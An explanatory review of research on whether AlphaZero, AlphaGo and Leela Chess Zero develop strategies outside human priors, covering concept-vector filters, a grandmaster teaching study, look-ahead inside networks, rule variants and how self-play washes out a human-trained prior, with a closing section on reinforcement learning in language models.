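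The next step is to look for prototypes, which are other positions where the chosen line scores higher than a rejected one on the same vector. If the activations at some depth are (5, 0) on the chosen line and (3, 4) on the rejected line, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so the position passes at that depth. If the activations are instead (2, 6) and (3, 1), the scores are 1 and 1.5, so it fails.

A real layer has so many activations (16,384) that some will fit by luck. In ten independent comparisons, an activation unrelated to the plan has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being higher on the chosen line every time, so about 16 of the 16,384 would pass. Many of the vectors also represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so most of the work is filtering them.

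### The choice of layers

The team searched two layers, the last one in the main body of the network and one in the part that produces the policy prior. It chose them by comparing the rank of activations from AlphaZero's games with the rank of those from grandmasters' games. Rank is the number of independent directions in a set of lists of numbers. The lists (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0) have rank 1 because they are all multiples of (1, 0), and adding (0, 1) raises the rank to 2.

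In the first of these layers, AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and human games had a rank of 7,857, a difference of about 5%. In the policy layer, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The board inputs had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so by this measure AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the human ones. Schut and colleagues take the extra directions as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games do not. But they call rank only an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and some of the extra directions may represent nothing useful.

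*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to search late layers. The researchers fitted sparse concept vectors and two other kinds of probe to a network that plays chess without search. The probes detected six human concepts, such as knight outposts, with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but mostly 50% to 65% in deep ones. The researchers conclude that the deep layers represent chess in a less human way. Alternatively, those layers might still contain the concepts in a form that the probes could not read.

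The concept vectors worked less well in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. A concept vector may therefore capture familiar arrangements of pieces as well as the concept itself.

### Teaching a weaker network first

Schut's team kept a concept only if another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero saved during training, could learn it from examples. For each concept, the researchers used the latest version whose top-ranked move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototype positions. That version could play chess but seemed not to have learned the concept.

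They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. On the training set, they adjusted the student to reduce

Σ π_T(a) log(π_T(a) / π_S(a))

where π_T(a) is the teacher's policy prior for move a and π_S(a) is the student's. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives them 20% and 80%, the sum is about 0.83. It falls to zero when the two agree. The researchers then counted how often student and teacher had the same favourite move in the test positions, which the student had not seen.

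A second student learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games as a control, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. The student that trained on prototypes improved much more on the concept's test positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

The student trained on prototypes did better than the one trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes evidently helped its play in general, so only part of its improvement was specific to the concept. The student and teacher also had the same design and shared their early training, so a concept that one can quickly teach the other may still be too hard for a person to learn.

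This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

### Comparing a concept with human games

The novelty filter asks whether AlphaZero's games describe a concept vector better than human games do. For each set of games, the researchers calculated basis vectors, a short list of directions that can be combined to approximate the activations. They then rebuilt the concept vector as closely as possible from each list. The novelty score is the squared error with the human list minus the squared error with AlphaZero's:

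novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The hᵢ are the human basis vectors, the aᵢ are AlphaZero's, and β and γ are the best-fitting weights. For example, if v = (3, 4), there might be one basis vector from human games, (1, 0), and one from AlphaZero's, (0, 1). The human vector can reproduce only the 3, which leaves an error of 4² = 16. AlphaZero's can reproduce only the 4, which leaves 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7, so the concept passes.

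The team kept a concept only if it scored above zero for every number of basis vectors they tried. This second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

Absence from human records is the closest of the four meanings of "outside human priors" to what the filter tests, but the filter is less strict. A concept can pass even if it can be described almost as well using human games as using AlphaZero's, and it may be an idea that grandmasters know and teach but seldom get to use. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure because almost any complicated idea resembles known ones once somebody puts it into words.

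### The grandmasters' scores

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four had held or went on to hold a world title, in some cases the women's or the blitz championship. The published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had studied AlphaZero's play closely as a member of McGrath's team, so at least one player knew its style beforehand.

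The researchers turned prototypes into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one puzzle, Black's king stands on f8 with weakened defences. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, whereas most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. According to the researchers, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, different for each player, with four puzzles per concept in each test.

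1. In the first phase, the player had two hours to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, or 7.5 to 10 minutes for each.
2. In the second, the player spent an hour studying AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles.
3. In the third, the player had another two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts.

The players also wrote down their reasoning, and according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

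| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For player 4, the paper gives an improvement of 6 points, which would be right if the last test had also had 16 puzzles.)

Luck alone is not a very likely explanation for the total improvement. If the lesson had no effect and every answer were independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 2% to 3% of the time. Player 1 accounted for 5 of the 11 additional solutions. The other three players together went from 13 correct answers out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a smaller improvement that could more easily be chance.

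Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles, it would be at least 0.3, however similar the individual changes were. The average would then be at most about 2.8 standard errors above zero instead of 7.

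### The bishop move to g5

The paper's main example is a concept on which one grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which puts White's bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, and if Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop then goes to e3. This gives Black a free pawn move, which 9.Bg5 is meant to provoke because the pawn on h6 weakens the shelter of Black's king.

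The difference matters if Black castles and the game continues 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. Black's knight move uncovers a bishop's attack on White's queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, a loss of two points by the usual piece values. White then continues developing pieces, with no immediate win. White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

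In a second puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2 on move 21. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn to open lines, pushing it to b4 in front of White's own king. The player missed this idea too. After seeing the solution, the player called 21.Qd2 "a useful move" but the push to b4 "not natural".

After the lesson, the same player found two of AlphaZero's bishop moves in new positions, 24.Bb3 for White and 22...Bc6 for Black. This is weak evidence by itself, because a player who solves a quarter of such puzzles without teaching would get at least two out of four right about 26% of the time.

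The puzzles also have no obvious common theme. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind them as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the position of a piece. They also compared the concept's vector with those of known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. They admit that their description may not capture the whole idea, and that it may not be clear why these positions form one concept for AlphaZero.

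The preprint claims novelty only for the combination of ideas. It acknowledges that provoking a pawn weakness "is not new and arises in human play". The more unusual part is a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage that works only because of one small pawn move.

The preprint also describes a concept that did not transfer to one grandmaster. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance 33.g4, but afterwards rejected another AlphaZero pawn advance, 18.a4. The grandmaster may have found the first move for reasons that did not apply in the second position. Puzzles for the same concept can also differ greatly in difficulty, which matters because each score depends on only four puzzles.

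### Why the players may have improved

The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and said that some contained "something new". One called a position "very complicated". These comments show that strong players could appreciate the solutions when they saw them. The test after the lesson is better evidence of learning, but its results have several possible explanations.

The first puzzles may have taught the players what kind of answer to expect. After 12 solutions in which the natural move was wrong, a player might look for stranger moves in every position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely to affect players who already search for non-obvious ideas in their normal work. Even so, the players knew they were looking at AlphaZero puzzles, a useful hint they would not have in a game.

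The experiment with networks controlled for this kind of general improvement by training a student on random AlphaZero positions. The human study had no such control, so it cannot separate the effect of learning a particular concept from that of getting used to AlphaZero's style or practicing for two hours.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers another explanation for the early mistakes. A grandmaster may know an idea and see it in the position, yet reject it after missing one critical move when calculating. In the bishop example, the idea of provoking the pawn is easy to state, but its value depends partly on seeing that White can leave the queen to be taken four moves later. On this explanation, a grandmaster who didn't play 9.Bg5 may have known the concept but miscalculated. Marking answers by their reasoning helps only a little, because a player who miscalculates will usually give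 the wrong reasons too.

Because AlphaZero's choice is used as the answer, a player's different move may be nearly as good and still count as a complete failure. AlphaZero's moves are almost certainly strong, though, and the required gap between lines removed many arbitrary preferences. The best move for AlphaZero may also be a poor choice for a person. One grandmaster objected that a recommended g4 was "practically" a wrong move. Schut and colleagues explain that AlphaZero and humans differ because AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible, while people also try to exploit an opponent's limited time, energy and skill.

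### Designing a stronger trial

Controlled studies of this kind are possible, at least with simpler tasks. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested 1,155 people on puzzles that involved collecting points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept several small losses early to reach much larger rewards. A program discovered this strategy in training, but people rarely did.

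The researchers randomly assigned participants to 30 populations of five generations, in which each generation could learn from the one before. Half of the populations had three machine players in the first generation. In 9 of these 15, people used the machine's strategy of accepting losses first in every later generation. In 14 of the 15 populations without machines, nobody found it. Each puzzle was new to the person solving it, so participants could not succeed by memorising moves. In the populations with machines, about 30% to 50% of people per generation could describe the strategy in writing. This is strong evidence that people can learn a machine's discovery and pass it on, although this strategy is far easier to learn than anything in the AlphaZero study.

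The easiest improvement to the chess study would be to test each grandmaster both on the concepts they were taught and on concepts that only another player had studied. General practice and a willingness to play unusual moves should help with both sets. A larger gain on the concepts they were taught would be evidence that the player had learned them.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) has language models write explicit rules for recognising good positions, then checks the rules on positions that look similar but have lost the advantage. Such positions would be another useful test for grandmasters. For example, they could be shown one where the bishop move to g5 provokes the pawn but achieves nothing. Players who had only learned to choose the odd-looking move would do badly on these.

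Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to compare explanations written with and without their method. The players preferred the explanations written with it in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so an even split remains possible. The study did not test whether the explanations helped the players play better.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) provides a better measure of success than agreement with one move. A player receives a written plan and continues for several moves against different replies, and Stockfish then evaluates the final position. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) converts an advantage of c hundredths of a pawn into a chance of winning, so an equal position gives 50% and a one-pawn advantage about 59%. A move almost as good as the engine's gets almost full credit. Comparing the result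 with the same player's result without a plan shows how much the plan helped.

The players in their main tests were language models. Naming a relevant concept, such as a fork, usually helped these models little, while plans based on concrete engine lines helped more. The grandmasters also saw concrete lines, without names for the concepts. A player could therefore benefit from AlphaZero's solutions without forming the general idea that the concept vector is supposed to represent.

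A larger trial could not rely on world champions. Suppose that studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would raise players' scores from 25% to 36%, half of the observed improvement, while studying the right concepts would raise them to 47%. A trial would then need about 310 answers per group, or 26 players attempting 12 puzzles each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the unrelated solutions did not help, six players per group would be enough. Both figures are minimums because answers from the same player tend to be similar.

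Schut and colleagues also suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to learn why it didn't choose them. This would be difficult for anyone outside DeepMind, but the team published all the study's puzzles, so other researchers could repeat the original lesson with more players and a control group.

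## Which part of a system a new strategy comes from

A move that people would not play can come from a program's value estimate and tree search, or from its prior. Many observers credit the value estimate and search. This is largely right for AlphaGo, which searched with a prior learned from human games. Demis Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's most famous move showed its ability to go beyond mimicking human experts. But other programs may have no human-data prior, and a prior learned from self-play can favour an unusual move before any search.

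An unusual move can come from at least five sources.

| Source | How it could lead to an unusual move | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The program practised positions that people rarely reach | Train the same program on other games |
| Policy prior | The network already ranks the move highly | Repeat the search with a different prior |
| Value estimate | The network rates the resulting position higher than people do | Repeat the search with a different value estimate |
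| Search | Looking ahead reveals a benefit that is not obvious at first | Change the number of simulations |
| Goal of the game | The rules or the scoring reward something people do not aim for | Retrain the program under other rules |

These parts influence one another during training, so it helps to distinguish the part that selects a move in the trained system from the part that created the preference for it.

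### AlphaGo's move 37

In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, according to Hassabis, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. According to Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations.

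The figure most likely came from the AlphaGo network trained to predict human moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report training it on 28.4 million positions from the KGS server. The players were strong amateurs, so the estimate may not be accurate for professionals. The network's first choice matched the player's move 57% of the time, but the paper includes no test of whether the network's very small probabilities are accurate.

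A probability of 1 in 10,000 is also less remarkable than it sounds. If 300 of the legal moves in each position had that probability, a person would play one of them 3% of the time, or about six times in 200 moves. Google gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

Move 37 is informative because AlphaGo chose it even though its prior gave the move a very low probability. Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high Q, the average evaluation from the search. But Q gave equal weight to the value network and to rollouts, and the fast policy that played the rollouts had learned from human games.

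Human games also influenced the value network. In the version that Silver and colleagues published, each of the value network's training games began with moves sampled from the prior trained on human games. For the version that played Lee, the training games came from AlphaGo's own fast self-play, which still depended on human-trained networks. So although the prior for that position did not select Move 37, human data may still have helped AlphaGo find it.

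Silver and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to AlphaGo's strength by removing parts and playing a tournament at five seconds per move.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| With a simpler pattern-based prior | 2,077 |
| Human-data prior alone, without search | 1,517 |

Every part of AlphaGo mattered, including the network trained on human games, which served as the prior for its search. The researchers improved a copy of this network through self-play until it beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original worked better as the prior. They suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. If so, human data may have helped AlphaGo find unusual moves by keeping more candidates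 in the search.

A version's rating measures how well it plays overall, so it can't show which part led to a particular move. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the 2016 paper lists the value network's evaluations, the average rollout results, the priors and the visit counts separately. The same figures for move 37 would show whether the value network, the rollouts or both scored it above the alternatives.

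### AlphaGo Zero without search

In AlphaGo Zero, the policy prior is in effect a record of earlier searches. Once searches have selected a move often enough, the network may choose it immediately, even if human players consider it bad.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search by having it always play the move to which it gave the highest probability. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the complete program. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui five games to none had a rating of 3,144, so the network alone would be expected to win about 37% of games against it.

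The network had evidently stored a great deal of what earlier searches found. The program still gained 2,130 points by searching each new position, but some of that gain may have come from the value estimate, which the version without search did not use. Testing a version that picked the move leading to the position with the best value estimate, as the one-ply form of TD-Gammon did, would help separate the effect of the value estimate from that of looking ahead.

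For AlphaGo Zero, then, we cannot tell from a move's novelty whether it came from the prior or the value estimate. If the program chooses a 3-3 invasion that a human-trained network rates as unlikely, its prior may already favor the move because of earlier searches and value estimates, and the current search may only confirm it. Finding out would require looking at the prior for that position, or replacing it and searching again.

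### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A program may still look ahead when its tree search is turned off. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any search.

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should represent h4 as important before White has played the first move.

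To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed version into the original. In the middle of the network, copying the activations for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the square of the first move and the one the researchers had changed, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

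The network also has a connection that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Cutting this connection, by setting one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind to zero, reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could identify the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

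These results are good evidence that the network uses look-ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult tactical puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they do not claim that the network uses it everywhere. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

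Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processes several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. Comparing a program with and without tree search underestimates how much it relies on look-ahead, because some of the look-ahead happens inside the network.

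A prior can also favor a worse move over a good one that ranked first in an earlier layer of the same network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines Leela's move preferences after each of its 15 layers. It collects 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the right move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

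The look-ahead still worked in these positions. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the chosen one. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits. The prior, however, favoured the safe move over the bold, correct one.

The researchers suspected that the final layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a broader set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before, so the preference for safety is useful in some positions. These causal tests cover only one network.

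Leela trains on games from self-play, so its prior preference for safe moves need not come from people. The same can be true of other programs, so when search overrules a cautious prior, that does not show that the search has corrected a human habit.

### New rules, new openings

Changing the rules is the most direct way to test how much a strategy depends on the game itself. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch under the normal rules of chess and under nine altered sets, using the same learning method and settings each time.

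| Rule | What happened in the opening |
|---|---|
| Pawns move only one square at a time | Four quiet pawn moves (c3, d3, e3 and h3) had 60% of the prior for White's first move, compared with 13% in normal chess |
| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | The move d4 had 66% of the prior, compared with 38% |
| Pawns can also move backwards | Black strongly preferred the French Defence |
| No castling | Black no longer strongly preferred the Berlin Defence |
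| Stalemate counts as a win | Openings changed little |

Some of these changes were unavoidable, since White cannot begin with d4 or e4 if pawns can move only one square. The French Defence is better evidence, because its opening moves are legal both in normal chess and in the version where pawns can retreat. AlphaZero had almost stopped playing it in normal chess, but advancing a pawn early is safer when it can move back later to defend weakened squares.

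A whole opening can depend on one rule, as the Berlin Defence does on castling, which is White's main reply to it. Tomašev and colleagues estimate that without castling, AlphaZero's prior after White's first move e4 spread over about 40 times as many continuations. It went from the equivalent of 20 billion equally likely sequences of moves to 810 billion.

They also compared whole opening sequences. A typical sequence from the version without castling was roughly 500,000 times less probable under the normal-chess prior. For the version in which stalemate wins, the factor was only about 12. Stalemate, normally a draw, occurs when a player has no legal move but is not in check. Changing the stalemate rule mostly affects the end of the game, which may explain why the openings hardly changed.

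Some of the differences could be due to chance in training. Only two of the four networks that McGrath and colleagues trained under normal rules favoured the Berlin Defence. The small factor for stalemate shows that separately trained networks can play similar openings, but it is a single comparison. Training several networks under each set of rules would show how much of each difference came from the rules.

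Middlegame judgements changed too. In normal chess, Tomašev and colleagues estimated a knight at 3.05 pawns and a rook at 5.63. When pawns could also move sideways, the figures fell to 1.8 and 2.99 because pawns became more useful. Giving up a knight for two pawns is usually a mistake in normal chess, but not in this variant.

A program can also play an odd move because its goal gives it no reason not to. In a version of chess that let players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero sometimes captured its own queen, mostly when it was already winning and had no need to. Its training rewarded a win equally however long it took, so such a capture did not reduce the reward if the win was safe. AlphaGo's training likewise counted every win as +1, whether by half a point or by twenty. A human player who values a larger margin might call a safe move weak even if it does not reduce the chance of winning.

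### How a human start can wash out

Self-play can remove the influence of human games from a prior that was first trained on them. AlphaGo Master, for example, started from human games but came to play the early 3-3 invasion. How quickly this can happen depends on how heavily each search weights the prior.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the visit counts in an AlphaZero-style search roughly solve this problem:

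maximise Σ y(a) Q(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a) / y(a))

Here y(a) is the share of visits that move a receives, Q(a) is its average value in the search, and p(a) is its prior. The first sum is large when the search concentrates on moves with high values. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, and is zero when the visit shares equal the priors. The weight of the penalty is

β = c √N / (M + N)

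where N is the number of visits so far, M is the number of legal moves and c is the exploration constant. In a chess position with 35 legal moves and c = 1, β is about 0.074 after 100 visits, 0.034 after 800 and 0.010 after 10,000. Longer searches therefore depend more on value and less on the prior.

With two moves, the solution gives half of the visits to the move with the lower prior once its value is higher by about 2β, however small its prior. This is how a move like AlphaGo's 37th can be chosen in a single search. AlphaGo used c = 5 in its match against Fan Hui. With that setting, β would be about 0.016 after 100,000 visits on an empty Go board, so a lead of about 0.03 would be enough. Values run from −1 to 1, so that lead equals 1.6 percentage points of winning chance. The search would first have to visit the move and measure the lead.

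A smaller lead can succeed over several rounds of self-play, because each search starts from a prior that the previous one has improved. Grill and colleagues also give a close variant of the formula that makes the arithmetic easier. In this variant, each round multiplies the odds of one move against another by exp(lead / β), where a round is one search followed by enough training for the prior to match the search result exactly.

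Suppose the odds of a good move against the usual one are 1 to 10,000 in human games. If the good move's value is 0.05 higher and β is 0.1, each round multiplies those odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65.

| Rounds | Probability of the good move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 15 | 15% |
| 19 | 57% |
| 25 | 96% |

The odds pass 1 to 1 in round 19, because ln(10,000) / 0.5 is 18.4. Grill and colleagues' main formula would take 15 rounds with the same numbers. If β were 0.034 instead of 0.1, the simpler version would take 7 rounds.

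A program that started with even odds would be 19 rounds ahead. But after 40 rounds, both programs would give the good move a probability above 99.99%, and nobody could tell from this choice which one had learned from human games. Real training takes longer because it moves the prior only part of the way towards each search result.

The calculation also assumes that the search tries the move, which may depend on random noise when the prior is as low as 0.0001.

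The other main assumption is that the value estimate is right. If it wrongly puts the good move 0.05 behind, the same arithmetic cuts the probability of playing that move from one half to less than 1 in 10,000 in 19 rounds. Self-play could then erase a sound human idea. When both sides share the error, as with KataGo's rings, game results may not correct it.

The smaller the lead, the longer it takes to reach even odds. With a lead of 0.005 instead of 0.05, it would take 185 rounds. If two moves are equally good, their values don't move the program away from the human preference. Traces of human training should therefore last longest in choices between nearly equal moves. AlphaGo Master's preference for enclosed 3-4 corners may be one such trace.

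### Language models trained on human text

Language models first learn to predict human text, which gives them something like a human-data prior. Many then undergo reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers, a program checks them, and training makes successful answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new strategies.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning used reasoning that the original models could already produce. The training often narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Learning from a stronger model's answers did add new reasoning patterns.

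Later studies found gains as well as losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve some other problems it had solved before. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a rare correct one.

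Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an artificial task so that they knew all the original training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. The training had built weak basic skills into reliable procedures.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how improving old skills can produce new abilities. A ten-step solution succeeds about 0.1% of the time if each step succeeds half the time, but about 35% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time. Such gains need not change everything inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

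The two main conditions for washing out also apply here. The model has to try the unusual answer, and the reward has to be correct. An answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance on each attempt has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts.
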